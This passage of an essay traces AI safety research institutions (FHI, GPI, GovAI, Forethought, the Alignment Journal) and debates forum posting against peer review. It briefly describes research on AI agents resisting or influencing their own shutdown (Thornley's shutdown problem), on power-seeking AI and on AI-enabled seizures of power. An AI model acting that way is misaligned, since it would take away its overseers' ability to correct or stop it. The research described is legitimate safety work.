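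Cohen's example concerns AI systems trained to imitate people. His own refereed paper argued that advanced systems trained by reward would probably kill everyone under certain conditions. He knew of no refereed paper arguing the same about advanced imitators, though he thought many safety researchers believed it. He suspected that no such paper existed because the claim was false. That is only a guess, since people who don't write papers also leave true claims undefended. Cohen suggested prediction markets on which forum claims would later pass review at a good journal. These would at least show how often forums make claims that referees won't accept.

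### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI was the field's most sustained attempt to work through ordinary academic channels. In late 2017, while Michelle Hutchinson was setting it up, the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2017) compared the plan to the rise of neoliberalism, whose leaders had trained academics to study and develop their ideas. The hope was that academics would improve effective altruism's ideas, which would then spread gradually through society. According to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors.

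In guidance for applicants to its fellowships, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) said that a paper could do good either by reaching decision-makers directly or by first influencing other academics. It considered prestige critical for the second route but irrelevant in itself for the first. GPI therefore shared Thorstad's view about getting a hearing, but it didn't think every useful paper had to impress journal reviewers.

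The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) published research agendas with open questions that academics elsewhere could take up, and ran a working paper series that included outside scholars. *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* lists seven new working papers that year, seven papers newly under review at top journals and two accepted.

The philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did well by academic standards. On its closing list, 21 of the 27 titles on decision theory and related ethics had been published or were forthcoming in journals, edited books or a reference work. Several were in *Noûs* and *Ethics*, two of the most selective journals in philosophy. Many of these papers are about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh a near-certain smaller one. Much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on the answer, and journal editors were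 plainly willing to consider such questions. Of the 13 titles on risks from AI, six had appeared in journals and one at a conference. GPI's researchers may have found it easier to publish on abstract problems than on AI, or the AI papers may have been newer.

The record in economics is harder to credit to GPI. The list includes papers in the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, but affiliates and outside scholars, not GPI's staff, wrote them and might well have done so anyway. GPI contributed more clearly through a programme for economists who had not yet started a doctorate. GPI lists 14 placements for them, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics and others at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Oxford. Leading departments evidently thought well of these people, but to gain influence by the academic route, GPI also needed them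 to keep working on its questions.

GPI also published its own critics. While on its staff, Thorstad wrote refereed papers disputing the enormous value that longtermists place on reducing existential risk and the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. Few community forums pay someone to do that. But GPI's best-known argument, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism", appeared in a book, *Essays on Longtermism*, instead of a journal. The book had an independent publisher, Oxford University Press, but its editors were Greaves herself, Thorstad and another GPI colleague.

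## The case for a protected research institute

GPI tried to persuade academics by meeting their standards, while FHI, its older neighbour at Oxford, tried to keep those standards from constraining its research. Bostrom thought the best setting for long-term questions was a small group with salaries, a shared office and years to think, whose members didn't have to teach or defend odd topics to a department. Forum writers have much of that freedom, but they rarely have a salary or a shared office.

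The main account of how this worked is the final report that Sandberg released in FHI's last week. He had worked there since January 2006, and he warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, by the journalist Tom Ough (2025), gives a fuller outside account, although most of the people he interviewed had also worked at FHI.

### How FHI worked

FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. Bostrom guarded his own time even more closely, arriving in the afternoon and working into the night. Tanya Singh, who held senior administrative posts there for five years, told Ough that she had knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times.

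His colleagues were more sociable. From about 2011 they had a central room with whiteboards around most of it. They wrote on these about anything from possible AI safety solutions to predictions about interstellar war, and left the more interesting notes up for days or weeks. Sandberg often didn't reach his office when he arrived because somebody had stopped him to explain an idea. FHI held very few planning meetings. Most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research, often informally.

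Over the years, FHI's researchers settled into a pattern of picking a neglected subject, doing enough work to show that progress was possible, drawing other people in, and moving on once the work could continue without them. By about 2010 they were winding down their work on the ethics of human enhancement and turning to AI. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Few departments would have let him spend years turning one chapter into a different book, and no forum would have paid him to write it.

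FHI tolerated eccentrics and gave little weight to credentials, as far as Oxford's hiring rules allowed. It could take chances on unusual people because their contracts lasted only two or three years. Sandberg explains that it was practically impossible to dismiss anyone at the university, so the only way to part with someone who didn't fit was to let their contract run out. He thinks that about 30% of the people FHI hired were offered an extension, and that the policy favoured those who loved the work over careerists.

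Richard Chappell, a philosopher, objected to this in the EA Forum thread about Sandberg's report. He argued that mid-career academics, especially those with families, would rarely leave a permanent post for a short contract, and he didn't think that made them careerists. Another commenter thought such contracts probably harmed people's mental health. Sandberg himself advises that long-term research needs stability. FHI gave that stability to a few senior people, but most of the others had to find another job within three years.

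It is hard to know how much the working method contributed to FHI's results. Its former staff can claim a long list of influential concepts, but a member whom Sandberg quotes thought that FHI depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who copied its organisational structure would achieve nothing. If so, the lesson may just be that Bostrom chose his colleagues well and then left them alone.

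Working in private also had a drawback. In 2019 FHI's staff used a private shared document to list and vote on things that might destroy the institute. According to Ough, one suggestion was that too much of the research stayed in private documents and so had little effect outside. It got 10 votes, and the most popular suggestion got 15. In his more personal *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote that FHI had developed a shared picture of the world and the future that may have needed more constant challenge. Strangers can challenge a forum post, though forum users can share assumptions too.

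### How money changed the research

In its early years FHI had too little money to do only what it wanted. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The researchers delivered what they had promised and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. They also had to produce papers that other academics would recognise as normal scholarship. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, with 32 more in preparation, and 43 articles and book chapters. Sandberg admits that they may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants.

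In a later example, the reinsurer Amlin gave FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study a problem in its own industry. Insurers tend to use the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, so an error in one model could hurt them all at once. The project produced a scoring system for this risk. Sandberg found the work useful and indirectly relevant, but not a natural fit.

FHI raised money more easily after *Superintelligence*. Martin's school at Oxford, Amlin and private donors had together given a little over £4 million by 2016. Open Philanthropy then made two grants, the larger of which, £13.3 million in 2018, was about three times that total. FHI could spend this money on whatever it thought mattered most. Researchers set up their own teams with wide autonomy, for example on biological risks. FHI also started a two-year programme for promising young researchers and scholarships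 for doctoral students.

Sandberg says these grants freed FHI, and they clearly did for the newer teams. But two of its best-known books, *Global Catastrophic Risks* and *Superintelligence*, came out in 2008 and 2014, before Open Philanthropy's money arrived. Martin had given much less, but he supported FHI for years and wanted it to work on big questions. Much of the 2018 grant was never spent, because the philosophy faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it. Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum, and FHI's history seems to support this.

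FHI's growth also caused trouble. Sandberg has compared Oxford to a coral reef, where unusual groups can survive in the gaps between old institutions, but FHI grew too big for its gap.

### The break with Oxford

FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although most of its researchers in later years weren't philosophers. The faculty had to process its grants, contracts and appointments. Carrick Flynn, one of FHI's administrators, once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The staff joked that 308 emails should be a unit of work called "the Oxford". In a comment on Sandberg's report, Flynn confirmed the number and said that Singh had indeed worked 21- and 22-hour days. Flynn was grateful to such colleagues but didn't want others to imitate them, because some had lost their health or damaged their family lives.

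Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. One commenter on Sandberg's report estimated that FHI still had at least £10 million, so the fundraising freeze need not have closed it. The hiring freeze did more damage, because an institute that appoints people for two or three years at a time shrinks quickly if it can't replace them.

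The delays also affected urgent work. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. But part of it would have paid outside software engineers, and the university found the grant too difficult to accept, so Kulveit gave up the expansion.

FHI then asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff said this was poorly received. The AI governance team left in 2021. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of good relations with Oxford. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom believes this set FHI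 back by about a year. By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, because he expected a critic to publish it first. In it he said he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He apologised and called the email disgusting. The university suspended and investigated him, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. While he was suspended he couldn't contact his colleagues, and they said the university refused to discuss FHI's future with anyone else.

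FHI's senior staff considered bringing in a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university, but none of these plans worked. Late in 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher learned of the closure in March 2024, when an IT worker asked him to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considered the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson recognised FHI's "important contribution" and said researchers elsewhere at Oxford would probably continue the work, but didn't mention the freeze. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. The email can't have started the conflict,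 since the freeze was already more than two years old.

### How far FHI was to blame

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also lists some of FHI's own failures. It put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take a message. It also kept its informal way of working for too long as it grew, and he thinks it only partly succeeded in becoming more organised.

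Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as FHI's administrator, was harsher in the thread on Sandberg's report. He thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship had probably contributed more than anything else to the closure. He said both sides were at fault for the breakdown during his time there, and he thought FHI could still have repaired the relationship then. He also criticized FHI's leaders for praising people who worked absurd hours instead of fixing the problem that made those hours necessary.

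Some of the faculty's complaints were petty. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* mentions complaints that staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and bought a visitor a SIM card but forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. The more serious difficulty was that the two sides valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the faculty's currency was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

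That difference is a weakness in the idea of a protected institute inside a university. The more the director shields researchers from academic standards, the less they produce that the university knows how to value. FHI brought in money and attention, but it needed exceptions and had not made enough friends who would grant them.

The faculty's account is mostly missing. Its chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with its public statement. Nearly all the evidence against FHI therefore comes from people who had worked there. They had little reason to flatter the faculty, so their criticism of Bostrom is fairly credible. But their criticism doesn't explain why the faculty kept a freeze in place for years, and the faculty has never explained this publicly.

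The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was more conventional than the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Ough had cited it as an institute that survived under the same faculty, but it closed about 15 months after FHI. GPI's closing page gave no reason, so we can't tell from the closure whether the faculty, GPI's funders or its own leaders had lost interest.

Other critics thought FHI's research was the problem. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of it was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. Like the anonymous effective altruists who wanted more attention to disaster research, Cremer objected to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate risks, and wanted researchers to study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. According to Ough, FHI's people usually reply that such work is valid but unlikely to bring quick results for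 a small institute. It is strange for researchers who prided themselves on long-term thinking to object that results would be slow. Seth Baum, who also studies global catastrophic risk, was less critical. He thought FHI's picture of a single AI system taking over the world looked outdated, but said that Bostrom had backed up his public prominence with significant research.

Some people were glad that FHI closed. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on human biotechnology, called the closure "good news" in *End of the Future of Humanity* because of the view of race and intelligence in Bostrom's email. This is a judgement about FHI's founder and his outlook, and it has little bearing on whether a protected institute is a good setting for research.

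### Whether independence solves the problem

The obvious response is to do the same work outside a university. GovAI, once FHI's AI governance team, has done so since 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions, but the immediate cause was that Oxford would not let its director, Allan Dafoe, keep his post while taking a senior job at the AI company DeepMind, even though GovAI's place in the university depended on him. Its leaders had already been considering a separate non-profit, partly because it would have much less administration.

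Independence has made it easier for GovAI to hire. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in one year, and a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in London and Washington. FHI had £13.3 million but had been unable to do anything similar.

But GovAI no longer does quite what FHI did. It aims to help decision-makers. One recent study examined whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. Another estimated that if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make dangerous pathogens and plan attacks, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. Governments can use such work now, and AI has advanced enough to make it urgent. It's also much easier to explain to a funder than the early work on existential risk was. GovAI's success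 shows that a team can thrive after leaving a university, but it is weaker evidence that independence protects strange ideas.

Forethought is a closer match. Four people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, founded it in mid-2024, and it names FHI as an inspiration. In its launch post, *Forethought*, the founders promised to stay small, take "weird" ideas seriously and let senior researchers choose their own questions. They planned to publish mainly on their own website and as preprints, for specialists in companies, think tanks and government. In its first year Forethought published more than 20 papers, including one on how a small group might use AI to seize power.

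The evidence of Forethought's influence is mixed. Forethought's *Donate* reports that its researchers advise staff at leading AI companies, and that 80,000 Hours counted their work among the main influences on its new ranking of the world's most pressing problems. But MacAskill also cofounded 80,000 Hours, according to his Forethought staff profile, *William MacAskill*, so the second example is not very independent. Still, 20 papers in a year is a lot for a small, new organisation, and funding them did not require anyone to send 308 emails.

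Forethought may find it harder than FHI did to discover new people. Its founders wanted to hire from the few researchers with the best track records on the future of AI. Several of these researchers built their records at universities, as MacAskill did as an academic at Oxford. FHI took more chances on people without such records. GovAI's fellowships now give some of these people a chance, but mostly those who want to go into AI policy.

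### Depending on a few donors

An independent institute does not answer to a university faculty, but it still needs someone to pay the salaries. When Forethought launched, it had enough money from two wealthy donors, whom the founders did not name, to last until about March 2026. The founders wanted another $1–2 million, partly to bring in more donors and partly to have two years' funding in hand. Even if the appeal succeeded, Forethought would have funding for only about as long as a researcher's contract at FHI. It has since raised enough to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. In another appeal, *Forethought has room for more funding*, its head expected that it might soon find more good people than it could afford to hire.

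GovAI is larger but has relied heavily on one funder. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million and two smaller funders had given more than $770,000 combined, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. About 80% of that money came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended almost $3 million more in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*.

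FHI had this problem even at Oxford, where donors also paid for most of its work. Donors could also disappear suddenly. In the summer of 2022, when FHI was already shrinking, some of its staff were travelling to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to long-term causes. His company collapsed that autumn, and FHI's reputation suffered by association. Working inside a foundation that funded other groups' research did not protect researchers either. Open Philanthropy had its own team for big-picture questions about AI, but Forethought lists that team, along with FHI and GPI, among the groups that no longer exist.

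None of these accounts suggests that Open Philanthropy told FHI what to conclude, but a large donor can narrow a field just by choosing groups that already share its view of the world. Sandberg was pleased that Open Philanthropy shared FHI's mission, and that agreement made its money so easy to use. A group that doubted the mission would probably have had to rely on ordinary academic grants and make the same compromises FHI had made in its early years.

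Sandberg hopes for many institutes that think differently and criticise one another, so that the failure of one matters less. This would help with the tendency of FHI's researchers to agree with one another, but less so if the institutes all relied on the same foundation. Open Philanthropy has at various times funded FHI, GPI, GovAI and LessWrong. If it stopped funding long-term research, several of them could be in financial trouble at once.

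GovAI has at least tried to protect itself. When it left Oxford, readers asked how an institute co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI published rules on conflicts of interest, said it did not take money from private companies, and promised to refuse any donation that might compromise its independence. That promise is much harder to keep with a donor that has supplied most of the budget than with a small one.

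## The case for moving ideas from forum to journal

In the fourth view, forums produce ideas quickly, and referees later test the ones worth keeping. Even Cohen, who wanted readers to defer to peer review, thought LessWrong ideas were worth taking seriously if somebody had later defended them in refereed work. Selecting ideas this way leaves out any good idea that nobody turned into a paper, and many people in AI safety have preferred not to write papers.

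### Why forum researchers don't write papers

In 2023 David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, described conversations with researchers outside universities and the big AI companies. Krueger had urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They answered that this took a lot of effort and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger said they might reach useful people they had never met. They agreed, but said they didn't know how to write such papers and didn't have the time or the wish to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should require the work they fund to be something outsiders could follow.

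Krueger also suspected, "cynically", that not publishing protected people from competition, because anyone interested in their subject had to come and talk to them. Commenters found this hard to believe. Anyone can follow a link to a forum post and read it for free, whereas many journal articles are behind a paywall. Someone who posts an idea without publishing it also risks losing the credit to an academic. It seems more likely that people don't publish simply because writing papers is boring, and people exaggerate how much effort boring things take.

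Some readers thought academics should move towards forums, rather than the reverse as Krueger proposed. A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong wanted academics to adopt forum publishing because comments arrive sooner than referee reports. The commenter recalled that neuroscientists had discussed a similar system in about 2003 but never switched because of "cultural lock-in".

A full-time alignment researcher made the more careful objection that getting results into a machine learning conference might halve the amount of research some people did, or do more harm than that if it changed what they chose to work on. This researcher had published no refereed papers on alignment in two years, but had got to know many neuroscientists by reading their papers closely and talking to them. Some of them said that only their collaborators and referees had ever read their work so carefully.

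Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that few people are so energetic, and thought that researchers weigh effort and benefit wrongly because the author does the work of writing a paper while most of the benefit goes to other people. It is also easy to believe you are making progress when you are repeating work you haven't heard of, which a referee would quickly point out. That seems right for most people, but it doesn't follow that funders can tell which projects deserve the extra months.

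The best evidence for Krueger's view came from a commenter who had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author. Others found an article too loosely tied to code and mathematics for them to tell whether it was wrong.

Several people suggested posting to arXiv and skipping the referees, but they disagreed about how easy this was. One believed that arXiv's moderators had made it clear they didn't want forum posts, while another pointed to alignment papers that arXiv had accepted with fairly rough formatting. The commenter who writes for both had helped turn two pieces of forum work into preprints, and thought the heavy rewriting they needed was worthwhile.

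### What the Alignment Journal offers

In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a refereed journal for the work that Krueger's critics had no good place to send. MacKinlay and Riedel wanted papers that deserve more rigorous review than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine learning conference, for example because they don't improve a standard benchmark score.

In its fuller plans that April, the Alignment Journal found fault with every existing venue. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Conferences favour short-term gains in capability, and their reviewers are rushed. Forums are very fast, but experts reliably read only the most popular posts closely. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) shares at least part of this diagnosis. When it gave up its single yearly deadline in October, it explained that conferences assign all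 their reviewers at once, so availability can matter more than expertise.

The journal's main remedy is to pay reviewers, whereas forum critics are unpaid. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and $100 more for each week before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early, would earn $1,200. The organisers thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because a typical American paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

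The organisers listed several problems with payment. Most government researchers, including those at Britain's AI Security Institute, could not accept the money, though they could send it to a charity. Editors would judge the quality of reviews, so they might reward their friends. Academics elsewhere might see the scheme as one more way for researchers to pocket donors' money.

The plan's approach to anonymity falls somewhere between Dai's and Thorstad's. Authors don't know who their reviewers are during the review, so reviewers can be frank. If the editors accept the paper, the journal normally publishes the reviewers' names, so reviewers have a reputation to protect. If the editors reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors may publish the exchange. The organisers admit that a hostile reviewer could therefore still get a good paper rejected without being named.

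Each accepted paper also comes with a summary by one of its reviewers, for an extra $300 under the April schedule. The reviewer explains what the paper adds, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. This would address the complaint that forum debates leave a long transcript and no clear result.

The organisers want AI to take over some editorial work, such as suggesting reviewers and flagging errors that a machine can check. Authors and reviewers may use AI freely. The Alignment Journal may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper, for $30 to $50, but would probably hold it back until the human reviewers had posted their own, so that they didn't all start from the same criticisms. In the longer term, the organisers are considering a form of review in which an AI acts as a neutral third party.

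### The first submissions

The organisers had hoped to take papers from April at the earliest, but the journal invited selected authors in September. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open to everyone.

That month the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and none published. It had filled three of the nine reviewer places on those papers, and two of the papers had no reviewer yet. The organisers' "ambitious goal" is to publish about a month after submission. They have promised to release their turnaround times, but they could not measure any until the first papers had finished review.

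One of the four papers shows what the journal could do for forum ideas. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 blog post that human value is fragile, so a future built on almost the right values could still be worthless. "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" turns this into a mathematical model. In the model, an AI system passes an idealised form of training, which guarantees that its goals match human values to a certain accuracy, and then optimises the world as hard as it can. The paper's theorem gives the conditions under which the result is still a catastrophe. Referees can check a theorem like this rather than argue about the original claim for years, as forum readers could.

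But the journal helps only after somebody has written the paper. It normally requires each submission to be on arXiv or a similar server already, so authors whose work looks too much like a forum post may have to get past arXiv's moderators first. The journal accepts preprints in any format, which saves authors some work, but Krueger's acquaintances, who didn't know how to write papers, would still need to learn or find a co-author.

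It is also less independent of the community than the journals Thorstad had in mind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports LessWrong, has given it some money, and its eight senior editors include Jan Kulveit, formerly of FHI, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate. Other editors, such as Benjamin Van Roy at Stanford and the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe in London, have conventional academic careers, and the organisers want many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. One reader complained that the announcement seemed written for LessWrong, citing "counterfactually positive impact" among other examples. An organiser replied that the team just tended to talk that way.

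### Whether referees can judge speculative philosophy

The most important question in the announcement thread came from a reader who thought most of the key problems in alignment are philosophical. The reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including work that was aimed at what really matters but was not yet clear even to its author.

One of the organisers was doubtful. The journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it, and even a slight reputation for softness could hurt a new technical journal. Separate sections for mathematics, experiments and philosophy might help, but would be hard to get right at the start. The organiser also asked whether reviewers could improve such work, and whether other researchers would learn anything from their approval. Still, the organiser agreed that a journal that left out the most important work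 would be pointless.

The organiser invited the reader to collect examples of the philosophy the journal ought to publish. The reader suggested a paper by Yudkowsky on decision theory, then some more exploratory essays, but conceded that the essays probably couldn't go in a journal as they stood and might be condensed into a good paper a fifth as long. This concession helps the organisers' case, because if the essays can be condensed, the forum is the natural place for the long version and the journal for the short one. However, the short version may leave out the most original ideas because the author cannot yet defend them.

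By September the Alignment Journal had settled on a middle position. It welcomes moral philosophy and will consider "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". But every paper must add to the understanding of AI itself, and the journal is unlikely to review work on AI governance or AI's effects on society. Editors will normally turn away position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

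These rules exclude a lot of strategic thinking. Bostrom's argument for putting safety ahead of speed is precise enough to be refuted, but it doesn't qualify because it concerns what humanity should want rather than how AI systems behave. An essay on whether governments should slow AI development would probably be excluded too. The journal may serve alignment theory well and still leave most strategic ideas on forums.

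### Other ways to get work reviewed

The journal had already tried some of its methods on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on the mathematics of alignment. It offered reviewers $200 for a useful report, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the summary, so each paper cost about $850. The Alignment Journal reported that the first reviews came promptly but that reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. The conference deadline may explain the early speed as much as the payments do. The organisers had feared quarrels over the summaries, but very few occurred.

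One ODYSSEY paper examined updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed on LessWrong in 2009. In it, Abram Demski asked when an agent that follows the theory would choose to keep following it instead of rewriting itself. According to the paper, the first published proofs on this question appeared only in 2025 and needed strong assumptions. Demski proved that in certain fair decision problems, an agent that trusts itself to take its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that Demski's theorems also rest on strong assumptions and that the proofs might seem anticlimactic, but he thought the definition of a fair problem could be useful well beyond this theory. The review gives newcomers a balanced assessment that they would struggle to get from 16 years of forum comments.

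According to its *Research candidates for evaluation*, The Unjournal commissions and publishes independent evaluations of research that could inform major decisions, mainly in economics, other quantitative social science, forecasting and policy. Its subjects include AI governance and catastrophic risks, so it covers some of what the Alignment Journal leaves out.

The Unjournal has also considered evaluating forum-style work directly. In *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), its team discussed a post by Toby Ord on how AI improves with scale. One suggestion was to spend about an hour reviewing a single disputed claim. The author would then not have to write a paper, which was the main obstacle in Krueger's conversations. But the team was broadly reluctant to move into technical AI safety, and was willing to publish with only one evaluator when necessary (The Unjournal, 2026). A signed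 review by one expert is useful, but it is closer to a good forum comment than to a journal's decision.

Funders can also commission reviews, and this has worked for broad strategic arguments that might not suit any journal. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith wrote a long report for Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. The foundation then paid reviewers and published their reviews. Their estimates of the risk by 2070 ranged from less than one in a million (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). The reviews did not settle this disagreement, but a journal's decision to accept or reject the report would have hidden it.

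### The shutdown problem, from contest entry to journal

Elliott Thornley's work on the shutdown problem went all the way from informal writing to a philosophy journal. The problem is how to design an AI agent that pursues its goals competently, shuts down when people press a button, and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. This is difficult because an agent with almost any goal can usually achieve more by staying switched on. MIRI researchers and a co-author from FHI had described the problem in a 2015 workshop paper but found no satisfactory solution.

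Thornley, a philosopher then at GPI, entered a contest called the AI Alignment Awards with a long document that explained why the problem is hard and proposed giving the agent incomplete preferences. Such an agent has no preference between doing five units of work and shutting down today, and doing 50 and shutting down next week. It does prefer six units today to five units today, so it still works well for as long as it runs. An indifferent agent would switch to whichever option came with a tiny bonus, but Thornley's agent would not. It therefore has no reason to use resources to delay or hasten its shutdown.

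For publication in *Philosophical Studies*, Thornley separated the problem from the solution. The article, which Thornley also posted on the Alignment Forum, proves three theorems. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents will sacrifice more. Thornley presented this as a puzzle for decision theorists, who could work on it without knowing the forum debates.

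Thornley developed the proposed solution separately, publishing an updated version on the Alignment Forum, where readers criticized it at length. Thornley and colleagues then wrote a preprint that tested part of it by training simple agents in small simulated worlds. So the referees at *Philosophical Studies* judged the narrower and more provable half of the original entry. Forum readers and experimenters were the first to examine the other half, which would matter more if it worked. The referees' reports are private, so it is hard to say how much the reviews improved the article and how much Thornley had already done.

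Thornley also had advantages that most forum writers lack, including a doctorate in philosophy, a salary from GPI and a problem that could be stated as theorems.

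## Where well-known strategic ideas first appeared

Thornley's work on the shutdown problem is easy to trace from contest entry to journal article. Older and more famous ideas are harder to trace, but people on every side of the debate rely on them. Dai thought updateless decision theory would probably not exist without forums, and Sandberg credits FHI with a long list of concepts.

To test such a claim, we need to know where the idea was first stated publicly, who employed its author at the time, when a refereed version came out and who usually gets the credit. Later versions can be misleading. The copy of *Existential Risks* (2002) on Bostrom's website has "Oxford University" under his name, but the original text gives an address at Yale. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* first dated that idea to 2009 and later to 2011, when the journal article came out. The earlier date was better, because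 Bostrom's *Information Hazards* had already appeared as a draft in 2009.

### Existential risk

Bostrom presented his paper on existential risks in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with nanotechnology, in Palo Alto, California. He then posted a longer version on the institute's website. In an accompanying note, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments and wondered whether the paper might become a Foresight white paper.

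Bostrom's "Existential Risks" came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002. Oxford's record lists the article as peer reviewed, and Bostrom thanked several anonymous referees, as well as Robin Hanson and the Foresight audience. But the journal was sympathetic, having begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism* under an association that Bostrom had cofounded. The article might have been harder to publish in a mainstream philosophy journal.

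The article sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom thought they needed a separate name because nobody can learn to manage them by trial and error, and because markets and single countries have too little reason to prevent them. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks, and he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

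Others had written about human extinction before Bostrom, including the philosopher John Leslie, whom Bostrom thanked. Bostrom's main addition was the category of existential risk, which also includes disasters that people survive, such as a permanent halt to technological progress.

The same article introduced differential technological development. Bostrom argued that someone will almost certainly break a ban on a profitable technology, and that a single violation could be fatal if the technology is, say, a tiny robot that copies itself and eats living things. He argued that people have more control over the order in which technologies arrive, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. For example, they could promote vaccine research and delay biological weapons.

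A philosopher at Yale tried out both ideas on members of an independent non-profit, then published them in a journal. Neither idea came from a forum, and FHI did not exist yet.

### Twelve ideas compared

The table gives the same facts for twelve ideas. Earlier statements of some of them may exist in private documents or on old mailing lists. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

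| Idea | Earliest known public statement | Author's employer or backer then | First known refereed version | Usual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 2001, talk and online draft, Foresight Institute | Yale | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2002 | Bostrom |
| Differential technological development | 2002, journal article | Yale | The same article | Bostrom |
| Astronomical waste | 2003, journal article | Oxford, before FHI | The same article, in *Utilitas* | Bostrom |
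| Coherent extrapolated volition | 2004, institute's website | Singularity Institute | None of its own; Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Yudkowsky |
| Pascal's mugging | October 2007, Overcoming Bias | Singularity Institute | *Analysis*, 2009, by Bostrom | Yudkowsky or Bostrom |
| Parliamentary model | January 2009, Overcoming Bias | FHI | *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024, by other authors | Bostrom and Ord |
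| Information hazards | 2009, online draft | FHI | *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, 2011 | Bostrom |
| Updateless decision theory | August 2009, LessWrong | None | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020, for a close relative | Dai |
| Unilateralist's curse | 2012, FHI paper | FHI and Oxford | *Social Epistemology*, 2016 | Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | 2018, working paper on Bostrom's website | FHI | *Global Policy*, 2019 | Bostrom |
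| "What failure looks like" | March 2019, Alignment Forum and LessWrong | OpenAI | None | Paul Christiano |
| Mesa-optimisation | Mid-2019, Alignment Forum and arXiv | MIRI | None | Evan Hubinger and colleagues |

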